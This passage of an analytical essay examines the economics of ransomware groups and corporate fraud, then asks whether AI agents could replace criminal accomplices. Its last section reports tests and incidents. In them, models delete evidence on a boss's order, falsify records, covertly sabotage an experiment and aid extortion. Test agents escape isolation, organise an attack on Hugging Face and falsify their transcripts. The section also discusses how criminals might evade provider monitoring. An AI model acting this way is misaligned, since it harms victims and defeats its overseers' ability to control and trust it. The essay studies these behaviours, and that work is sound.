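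Collier and colleagues argue that a service economy in crime creates many dull jobs, much like technical support, without the excitement that draws people to hacking. The customers of a booter need no skill because somebody else does the tedious work for them. Each new customer adds to that work, so a supplier can't serve an unlimited number of people, even though he can copy his program for free.

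Booters are cheap and technically simple. Ransomware pays far better, which makes boredom easier to bear, but Conti's staff complained of much the same boredom. At The Gentlemen, one administrator built the software, ran the servers, paid the affiliates, handled negotiations and even took part in some attacks. Such a group probably depends on its administrator's willingness to keep doing all this work.

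The findings also suggest that police could aim to wear administrators down, even if they arrest no one. A raid may force an administrator to rebuild his servers and reassure his customers, and if raids happen often enough, he may give up. This doesn't always work. In July 2025, police disrupted more than a hundred of the servers of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, but the group soon resumed its attacks.

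### What victims paid

Victims are paying less often. Chainalysis put ransom payments at $1.1 billion in 2023 (ASIS International, *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*) and $892 million in 2024. Payments were probably flat in 2025, while the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50 percent. Chainalysis's first count for 2025 is $820 million, but it expects the total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, just as its 2024 total rose from an initial $813 million.

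Chainalysis estimated that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, a record low. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported another record low among its clients in the second quarter of 2026, and only 15 percent paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of victims paid, but it counted only those whose files attackers had encrypted. The higher rate among these victims is consistent with LockBit's broken promises, since a victim can test a decryption key but can't confirm that stolen data has been deleted.

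The average payment Coveware reported for that quarter was almost $1.9 million, and the median was $150,000. A few very large payments, some of them from law firms whose confidential files a group called Silent Ransom had stolen, account for most of the difference.

### How many groups, and how large

Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, but several brands can belong to the same people. S-RM, a firm that responds to cyber-attacks, dealt with 67 groups in its cases that year, up from 58, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Check Point Research counts groups that publish victims' names on their sites.

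| Quarter | Active groups | Victims claimed by the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 51 | 68% |
| July–September 2025 | 85 | 57% |
| January–March 2026 | 71 | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | 93 | 58% |

The last share comes from *Ransomware Landscape Shifts in Q2 2026 with Increased Group Activity* (2026), ThreatCluster's summary of Check Point's findings. The ten largest groups had about 123 victims each that quarter and the other 83 had about 11 each, out of 2,139 in total. Victims who pay quickly never appear on these sites, so the table may understate the groups that are best at getting paid. The table is also sensitive to single campaigns. Cl0p's victims made up about 6 percent of the total in early 2026.

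The largest group's share has fallen more steadily. LockBit accounted for 20 to 30 percent of published victims before the police operation. Qilin led in early 2026 with 16 percent, and The Gentlemen led the next quarter with 13 percent. Attackers who belonged to no group made up 17 percent of Coveware's cases that quarter, more than any group. They resemble the cocaine dealers of the 1980s who made a good living without an organisation. Check Point Research reported in November 2026 that ransomware had since reached record levels.

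### Policing or easy entry

There may be so many small groups because the police have broken up the large ones, or because starting a new one has become so cheap that many people do it. Europol mentions both explanations, along with rivalry between criminals.

The timing somewhat supports the first. The number of groups grew from 51 to 85 after LockBit fell and BlackCat disappeared, as their affiliates looked for new suppliers. But Check Point Research argues that policing also leads to concentration later, because the surviving suppliers take in the displaced affiliates. Qilin and Akira seem to have gained this way. If this account is right, the number of groups should fall once the affiliates have settled, as it did in early 2026.

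The number of ransomware groups then rose to a record 93 in a single quarter, which is easier to explain by low costs. A new group can build its software from leaked Conti and LockBit code, buy access for a few hundred dollars and use AI to help with programming. The Gentlemen named no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026. The group's leaked chats show only nine active accounts. Unlike most newcomers, its founder had a stock of about 14,700 network devices that he or his partners had already broken into.

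Starting a ransomware group is much easier than building a large one. Of the 21 new groups that Check Point Research recorded in early 2026, most claimed fewer than ten victims, and Qilin alone claimed more victims than the fifty smallest groups combined. New groups struggle partly because affiliates and victims have no reason to trust them. DragonForce tried to bring several groups together under its own name and called itself a cartel, but Check Point Research found that this was mostly marketing.

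Low entry costs therefore probably explain why there are so many small groups, and policing explains much of why large ones don't last. Neither explains why BlackCat's operators chose to close a business that other criminals still wanted to use.

The Gentlemen may soon face the same pressures. In May 2026 someone offered its internal data for sale at $10,000, about half of what a supplier would earn from the $190,000 ransom. The administrator dismissed the seller in a forum post and announced improvements to the software. His group finished the quarter with more victims than any other group.

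## Large-scale wrongdoing inside lawful companies

LockBit had 194 affiliates when the police seized its systems. Volkswagen had about 600,000 employees in September 2015, when it admitted selling diesel cars with software written to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and Volkswagen kept its banks, suppliers and dealers while it was selling them.

### How a lawful firm carries an illegal act

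The courier company that bribed an inspector kept every legal service that the smuggler lacked. It can also grow without making the bribe any riskier. Suppose it has 10,000 employees and thirty of them know about the bribes. If each of the thirty has a 2 percent chance of exposing the company in a year, the company has a 55 percent chance of getting through the year unexposed. Hiring another 10,000 drivers doesn't change that figure. Almost everyone who joins a drug gang knows that it sells drugs, but a new driver learns only her route, so she has nothing to tell a prosecutor and doesn't ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prison.

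The thirty are also cheaper to keep quiet, because they already have salaries, pensions and careers to lose. The company provides these for ordinary business reasons, whereas a criminal employer has to pay above the going rate to get the same effect.

A smuggler has to hide his whole business, while a courier company can operate openly and hide only a few illegal payments among thousands of genuine ones. This makes the company hard to suspect. But it also keeps records that regulators can inspect, and courts know where to find its money, so it is fairly easy to punish once somebody knows what to look for.

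### Volkswagen's test software

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States and accepted a detailed account of its conduct. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market and concluded that it couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and still attract enough buyers. They borrowed an idea from Audi, another company in the group, and wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during a test, but on the road it could emit up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

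Some engineers objected, and the question went to a senior manager. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

After that, the scheme needed hardly any more accomplices. Volkswagen installed the software in almost 600,000 cars for the American market, and neither the workers who built them nor the dealers who advertised "clean diesel" had to know about it. Volkswagen could also use an outside supplier, whereas a drug organisation can't order even a modified shoe from a reputable manufacturer. Bosch, a large engineering company, provided the software that ran the engines, and German prosecutors fined it €90 million in 2019 for failing to supervise its staff properly.

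The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem after paying West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road, partly in the hope of showing how clean they were. The results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens emitting 5 to 35 times the legal limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were to blame. In August 2015 an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told California officials about the software. About forty employees then destroyed thousands of documents.

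The secret had lasted about nine years. If forty people had known it from the start, each with a 2 percent chance per year of revealing it, the chance of it lasting that long would have been less than one in a thousand. For a 50 percent chance, each person's risk would have to be about 0.2 percent a year. Nobody knows how many people knew, and a case that became famous for its length is bound to overstate how well employees usually keep secrets. Still, a salaried engineer who fears for his career is probably much less likely to talk than a drug dealer who faces ten years in prison.

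Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and its total costs, including compensation and buying back cars, exceeded €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for forty months and the other for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison, with the longer term being four and a half years. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal and has denied wrongdoing. His trial began in 2024 but stopped because of his health. In 2016, the year after its admission, Volkswagen sold more than 10 million vehicles and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker.

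### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

Thousands of employees took part in wrongdoing at Wells Fargo, an American bank. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank accepted that between 2002 and 2016 its sales targets had led staff to open millions of accounts and sell other products without customers' consent. Some employees forged signatures, and others changed contact details so that customers wouldn't receive the bank's letters.

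The accounts earned the bank almost nothing. When it first estimated in 2016 that about 2 million might be unauthorised, it had refunded $2.6 million in fees, or about $1.30 an account. Branch staff opened them to keep their jobs and earn bonuses, and senior managers could report to investors that each household was buying more products. The larger benefit probably came through the share price, which an illegal enterprise doesn't have.

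By the exposure formula, a scheme with thousands of participants should have collapsed within weeks. One reason it didn't is that staff mostly complained to the bank itself. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for these practices and treated them as individual offenders. Executives were reassured that only about 1 percent of staff lost their jobs this way each year. Staff who complained also risked their jobs. In 2017 the US labour department ordered the bank to pay $5.4 million to a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud.

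The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $3 billion under the 2020 settlement. John Stumpf, its former chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

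The most unusual penalty was a limit on size. In February 2018, sixteen years after the misconduct began, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The limit stayed in place until June 2025.

### Price-fixing among electrical manufacturers

A price-fixing agreement between companies is harder to run than a fraud inside one, because no manager can give orders to a rival's staff. American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment still fixed prices in the 1950s. According to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, their price-fixing meetings were a "way of life" in an industry with sales of about $1.7 billion a year.

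The companies had the same trouble with cheating as the bookmakers' cartel in New York. George Burens, a manager at General Electric, testified that his superior, Arthur Vinson, had pressed him to resume fixing prices. Burens replied that he had tried it and it didn't work. According to Time's *The Price Fixing Case*, a colleague complained that competitors had used the meetings to get General Electric to commit to a price, and "only made suckers out of us". Vinson denied giving any such instruction. General Electric had a written rule against price agreements, so a manager who received a hint to break it had no proof that anyone had told him to.

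*The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), by the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner, reconstructs who talked to whom in three of the conspiracies, those in switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits), transformers and steam turbines. Turbines were the most complicated to price. The federal court's opinion in *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co* (1965) describes machines of many sizes and types, with detailed specifications, that took two or three years to build.

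OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* reports that the switchgear, transformer and turbine conspiracies centralised complicated work and left simple work to people lower down, the opposite of what theories of lawful organisations predict. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies had two levels, so lower-ranking managers could handle the routine agreements and shield the executives above them. Turbines raised too many ambiguous questions for this, so communication in that conspiracy was the most centralised.

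Pressey, Vanharanta and Gilchrist (2014), in *Towards a typology of collusive industrial networks*, summarise the study as showing that secrecy leads to centralised networks. This fits the turbine conspiracy but not the other two. A safer conclusion is that secrecy and product complexity both shaped who talked to whom.

Baker and Faulkner also examined who received a guilty verdict. The people most at risk were those with the most contacts in a conspiracy, followed by anyone in one of the two decentralised conspiracies. Top executives were at more risk if they had worked on turbines, presumably because they had to take part in the discussions. Middle managers also faced a higher risk. The finding about contacts seems to conflict with the study of imprisoned drug dealers, in which those with larger core networks went longer before arrest. But a dealer's contacts may warn him about the police,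 whereas in the electrical case the investigators already had the companies' names, and each extra contact was another possible witness.

The courts fined 29 companies and 45 employees a total of $1,924,500 and sent seven employees to jail for thirty days, according to Brooks (1969). The fines were about a tenth of one percent of a year's sales. Customers then sued for damages, which cost the manufacturers more than $150 million after tax, according to a US Federal Trade Commission paper. The meetings apparently didn't resume, but in 1963 General Electric announced a new pricing policy for turbines, with a simplified price book and a promise to refund recent customers if it cut its prices. Westinghouse soon followed, and the two companies could then keep their prices close together without meeting. An illegal enterprise could hardly coordinate with its rivals by publishing its prices. The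 government eventually objected, and the two companies agreed to stop in the 1970s.

### How much fraud stays hidden

These cases all came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate how many frauds go undetected, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that failed in late 2001 after hiding its debts, and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched among these companies for the next Enron.

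Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny came too late to deter them. If, hypothetically, 30 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients were caught but only 10 in every 1,000 of the others, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three. This assumes that both groups cheated equally often and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients.

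The answer depended on what they counted as misconduct.

| Type of misconduct | Cases found | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

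They preferred the first two types because new auditors are well placed to find them, and pooled them to get a detection rate of 33 percent (range 24 to 45 percent). In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing this by 0.33 gives their best-known estimate, that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year (range 7 to 14 percent). Using the 47 percent detection rate for the lawsuits themselves would have given about 7 percent.

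"Fraud" is a loose word here, as they acknowledge. The companies settled the lawsuits, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Eight measures from 1998 to 2000 showed no sign that they were, which is fairly reassuring. A comparison of frauds discovered in 2004 to 2006 also found no significant difference, but it covered only 53 cases, and former Andersen clients still faced more of the lawsuits.

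Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because even intense scrutiny probably missed some frauds. But the estimate could be too high, because nervous new auditors may have classed doubtful entries as misstatements, and lawyers may have sued Andersen's former clients on weaker grounds. The data mostly come from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, so they can't show how much fraud there is now.

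Hiding a fraud for years can cost more than the original loss justifies. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about twenty years, partly through bad acquisitions that alone cost it $300 million.

### Who exposes it

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It finds that employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries all played important parts in detection, which didn't depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo fit this pattern quite well, though in Volkswagen's case outside researchers started the process.

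Employees often know the most about wrongdoing, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. Most employee whistleblowers whose names were known reported losing their jobs, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed. Financial rewards make employees more likely to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a person who reports a fraud can receive between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed about two in five frauds there, compared with about one in seven elsewhere. This gap is large, although health care may differ in other ways too.

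Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. Suppose an employee expects reporting to cost her $1 million in future earnings and thinks her report has a one in four chance of succeeding. At a 10 percent share, her expected award exceeds that loss only if the penalty is more than $40 million. Such rewards do little about small frauds, but they give large lawful companies something like the problem Reuter described for criminals, because the bigger the scheme, the more each person who knows about it can gain by talking.

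Leniency does the same for price-fixing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity from prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, provided it meets certain conditions. A company therefore has to worry that a rival will report first. Suppose, for example, that each member of a cartel expects another $100 million in profit, a 15 percent chance that the authorities will discover the cartel unaided, and a fine of $300 million if they do. Keeping quiet is worth an average of $55 million if no member reports, but a company loses $300 million if a rival does. If it can report first and pay nothing, it should do so once it thinks the chance of a rival reporting is above about 15 percent. Without leniency, reporting would cost it the full $300 million, so it would have no reason to report.

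When makers of computer memory chips fixed prices around 2000, Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Infineon $160 million, as Pressey and colleagues note. Micron, which had cooperated first, paid no fine. Applications for leniency in the United States rose from about one a year before the policy changed in 1993 to more than one a month afterward. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that discoveries of cartels rose after the change and then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones, though better concealment could also explain some of the fall.

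### What happens when a firm loses its legal standing

Reuter's argument was about enterprises that sell goods or services the government has banned, so Volkswagen, which sold cars, doesn't contradict it. If companies like Volkswagen can stay large while breaking the law because they have legal standing, a company that loses that standing should shrink quickly.

Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide at the start of 2002. In March the Justice Department charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients had begun to leave before the verdict, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing listed companies in the United States. Its employees were as skilled as before, and many soon did the same work for other firms. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm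 remained.

A criminal conviction alone doesn't have this effect, as Volkswagen's guilty plea shows. An auditor depends on its licence and its reputation for honesty far more than a carmaker does. Since then, prosecutors have nevertheless often avoided convicting large companies. In Wells Fargo's case, they agreed to suspend the criminal charge and drop it after three years if the bank kept to the agreement's terms.

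Most of the staff at Bernard Madoff's firm in New York worked in a lawful share-trading business. On another floor, a small group ran a wholly fraudulent investment fund, paying old clients with new clients' money and inventing the trades on their statements. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff and failed to act on them. By the time he confessed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist. Dyck and colleagues note that he paid employees such as Frank DiPascali lavishly to keep quiet, and that they also stole from him.

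## AI agents in place of human accomplices

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Madoff had to buy his employees' silence, but an agent draws no salary and faces no prison sentence that it could shorten by informing. A criminal can also run many copies of it at once. If the copies don't inform on him, cost little and can work together, he might do the work of a hundred people without hiring anyone. Informants and the high price of risky labour would no longer keep his enterprise small.

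It matters that a criminal's copies are cheap, that they keep silent and that they can work together. If they couldn't work together, he would have to manage every one of them himself.

### Whether an agent informs on its user

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would do him more harm than good. Such an agent avoids needless risks, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It has no interests of its own, so a prosecutor can't tempt it to testify against him with a plea bargain. It also wouldn't act on impulse, as many offenders do, and its user might be able to erase its memory. It could hide its crimes from him so that he could plausibly deny knowing about them.

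O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, partly because they fear punishment. Replacing them with AI agents that have no commitment to the law would remove that check. Likewise, a company staffed by such agents would have no equivalent of the employee who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Using agents in a drug gang would remove less of a check, because everyone there has already agreed to break the law.

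*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models as agents who receive instructions to cheat. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A prohibition specific to the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80 percent of people cheated when they could set the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to write rules for it. A user can therefore get a dishonest result without giving a dishonest order, much as General Electric's managers hinted at price-fixing.

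Some models report wrongdoing, at least in tests. The developer Theo Browne built one such test, SnitchBench, in 2025. It gives a model tools such as email and four documents, each more incriminating than the last, from a fictional drug company that is falsifying a clinical trial (dev.ua, *Whistleblower Champion*). Another model then searches the logs for attempts to contact the authorities or the press, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who ran the test himself. xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80 percent, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the models least likely to report anything.

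*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models in a role closer to that of a criminal's employee. Each one monitored staff messages at a fictional bank and was told to obey the chief executive and protect profits. It read messages from an employee who had found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the agent that he had dealt with the man permanently and ordered it to delete the man's messages.

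Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model and sorted the 160 responses by hand. The agents followed the order in 105 responses, and in 85 of those they acknowledged the fraud or the violence in their written reasoning. Twelve of the 16 models obeyed at least once, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Only 16 responses included an attempt to get help, ten of them from GPT-5.2.

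Grok 4 reported the drug company every time in SnitchBench, but it deleted evidence in five of its ten runs at the bank. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A criminal writes the agent's instructions himself, so he should expect behaviour closer to the bank runs than to SnitchBench.

A criminal who uses an AI agent in place of an accomplice still can't be sure what it will do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder who is closing his start-up and has paid himself $35,000 from its accounts. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from the records, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, reported it to the company's lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder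 ordered it to stop.

An agent can also pretend to cooperate. In a separate simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and secretly altered it in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other eleven models acted covertly, and it did so once. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would provoke such behaviour, and Gemini often wrote that it might be in a test, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. A criminal who found out about even one such episode would have to check his agents' work, as the numbers banks checked their clerks.

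A small chance of being reported matters more with an AI agent than with a human accomplice, because a busy operation gives the agent so many chances to report. If an agent reports its user on one task in a thousand, and he gives it a thousand tasks a year, the chance that it never reports him that year is about 37 percent. He could remove its email access, but an agent that negotiates ransoms has to be able to send messages.

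So far, models seem much more likely to refuse a criminal than to report him. A refusal makes more work for the criminal but doesn't put him in prison. Refusals may also be becoming more common. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests for computer attacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 had, though it also refused more legitimate requests.

### What a copy costs

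An agent doesn't need the extra pay that the pharmacist wanted for risking prison, because nobody can imprison it. It also supplies skills that a criminal might not find among the people he knows.

Anthropic described the best-known case in August 2025. One criminal had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into networks and chose which files to copy. It then read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought the work would otherwise have required a team.

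The Anthropic customer had seventeen victims, about as many as each of The Gentlemen's nine active accounts claimed in the first quarter of 2026, so a skilled human attacker with a good supplier can achieve something similar. Using an AI agent instead saves on commission and wages. Anthropic's most expensive personal subscription cost $200 a month at the time, at most a fifth of an ordinary monthly salary at Conti. Anthropic didn't say how much this customer paid for its service, or whether any of his victims paid him.

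In the same report, Anthropic described someone who apparently couldn't have written ransomware unaided but built it with Claude and sold it for $400 to $1,200. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers tended to move on when they met stronger defences. AI seems to have let them attack many more targets without making them much better at attacking difficult ones.

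In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. A government isn't short of loyal staff, so this case is evidence about the cost of labour, not about the risk of informants.

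These savings apply to work done at a keyboard. No copy of a program can drive a lorry full of heroin.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A hundred cheap workers are useful only if somebody organises them. The best evidence on whether AI agents can organise themselves comes from an accident during a test of hacking skills that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents in the test isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

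Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

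No person told the agents to attack. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) uses a distinction between crimes with AI, such as the extortion of the 17 organisations, and crimes by AI, in which the system acts outside what anybody intended. He also asks whether theories of crime written for people will explain what groups of machines do. The theory of recruitment, at least, fits this case badly. The Chicago gang could watch a foot soldier for years before trusting him with money. More than fifty agents joined the message board within hours of the first message, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help one another.

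One agent soon began to act as a manager. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents who received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this manager. The agents also developed signals for claiming shared equipment or telling others to stop using it.

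Some agents even ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Others tried to recruit agents that had little left to lose. The criminals in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model sometimes worked only under threat of punishment, but these agents made sacrifices for the group in response to little more than argument and some pressure.

The agents' coordination was far from perfect, as they duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict. Activity dropped sharply once the main coordinators' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use, much as Conti's staff stopped work when their boss disappeared. Many of the agents had also received an impossible task, so they shared the aim of finding a way to get a passing score. A criminal could give his agents a common aim in their instructions, but agents working for rival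 criminals would lack that reason to cooperate.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported that OpenAI's Michael Dalton, who presented the company's findings in August, expects criminals to use groups like this deliberately in the near future. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves quickly. It doesn't show whether a criminal could keep such a group working on one project for a year, since this one lasted less than a week.

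### What the provider can see

The most capable models mostly run on their developers' computers, so the developer receives everything an agent reads and writes. Anthropic discovered both the extortionist and the spies this way. A criminal who replaces ten accomplices with ten copies of a hosted model no longer has to trust those people, but he now depends on a company that wants to catch him.

By the earlier exposure formula, with a yearly risk of 2 percent per person, a group of ten has an 82 percent chance of avoiding exposure for the year, and one person working with agents has a 98 percent chance. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the agents' provider detects the work, the lone person's chance falls to 0.98 × 0.80, or 78 percent, which is slightly worse than with nine human accomplices.

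| Yearly chance that the provider detects the work | One person's chance of getting through the year | Human group with about the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 1 person |
| 5% | 93% | 3 or 4 people |
| 20% | 78% | 12 people |
| 50% | 49% | 35 people |
| 80% | 20% | 81 people |

A 20 percent risk of being caught through the provider is about equal to the risk from eleven accomplices. If agents replace two or three people, a criminal is safer with the people. If they replace fifty, the agents are much safer, and they are still safer if the provider catches half of its criminal customers.

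These figures treat every detection as an arrest, which overstates the danger to the criminal. Anthropic closed the extortionist's accounts, but a customer who loses an account can try to open another. If only a quarter of detections led the police to him, the 20 percent risk would fall to 5 percent, and his chance of getting through the year would be 93 percent.

A provider can also hold all the evidence and fail to notice it. OpenAI's agents had set up an earlier message board inside the company's systems. Staff dealing with a server outage wiped it without knowing it existed, according to Axios, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced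 it.

AI agents leave records that, once someone looks at them, are better evidence than most informants could give. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate erasable memory with ChatGPT's temporary chats, but OpenAI keeps those for thirty days, and in 2025 an American court in a copyright case ordered it to keep conversations it would normally have deleted. Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand full transcripts and could reconstruct roughly when each agent had joined the attack. The agents had tried hard to falsify these records and had succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale.

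A criminal can avoid the provider by downloading a publicly released model and running it on machines he controls. Nobody else then sees the work or keeps a log, and he can retrain the model to refuse less often. The strongest models in 2026 cannot be downloaded, so he gives up some capability, and he has to find and pay for the machines.

### When every copy has the same weakness

Human accomplices differ, so if one lookout refuses a job, another may take it, and if one talks, the others may keep quiet. Copies of the same model mostly behave alike. In Rivasseau's test, 11 of the 16 models behaved the same way in all ten runs, with seven always obeying the chief executive and four never obeying. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 obeyed in exactly half of their runs.

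The uniformity of AI copies helps a criminal as long as they do what he wants. If ten copies share one flaw that has a 2 percent chance of coming to light, he runs the risk of having one human accomplice, rather than ten, who each have a 2 percent chance of exposing him. But any trouble affects all ten copies at once.

The same flaw affects every other criminal who uses the model. After the extortion case, Anthropic built a detector for similar activity, and such a tool can find customers who don't know one another. Police can't do this with human accomplices, because learning how one bookmaker's clerk gave himself away doesn't expose other bookmakers' clerks. A developer can also change a hosted model overnight, so an agent that did a job on Monday may refuse it on Tuesday. The criminal would notice a refusal at once but might never notice the detector.

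### Agents that hire people

Some criminal jobs need a person to carry cash, collect a parcel or hand over a gun. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents can already hire people for these jobs through online labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. The user gives the agent a payment card or a login, and the agent writes the messages, fills in the forms and pays the worker.

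RentAHuman is a platform for AI agents to hire people. Its listings have included photographing a place, tasting a food product and attending a meeting. In February 2026 an agent advertised for someone to stand outside a private club in Barcelona at 19:30 and hand its user a cold Pepsi. Krook admits that the platform attracts jokers and that some users call it a scam. He gives no example of an agent that has hired people for a crime, so his argument is about what such hiring makes possible.

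An AI agent could recruit people for crimes much as criminals recruit teenagers online, a practice that worries Europol. It could write to hundreds of candidates at once and divide a crime into tasks that each look harmless. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan.

A worker who doesn't know that an errand is part of a crime is usually innocent, and an AI agent can't be guilty because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Prosecutors can still charge a user who ordered the crime, provided they can find him. What Krook calls a responsibility gap arises mainly when the user is anonymous, or when he asked for something lawful and the agent broke the law to achieve it. Krook proposes making users and workers liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge.

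Hiring workers also brings back the risk of informants, which using agents had removed. Suppose the person in the earlier example, with a 20 percent risk from his provider, uses 20 such workers in a year and each has a 2 percent chance of leading the police to him. His chance of getting through the year drops from 78 to 52 percent. A worker who ran one errand knows much less than a gang member, so 0.5 percent may be more realistic, and his chance would then be 71 percent. But a worker who didn't knowingly do anything wrong has no reason to keep quiet when the police call.

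The need for human accomplices varies greatly between criminal trades. An extortionist who collects in cryptocurrency may need people only to launder the money, and he can buy that service from a network that already employs them. A drug wholesaler needs drivers, packers and street sellers every day. Agents could keep his accounts and arrange his deliveries, but he would still employ most of the people who could inform on him.

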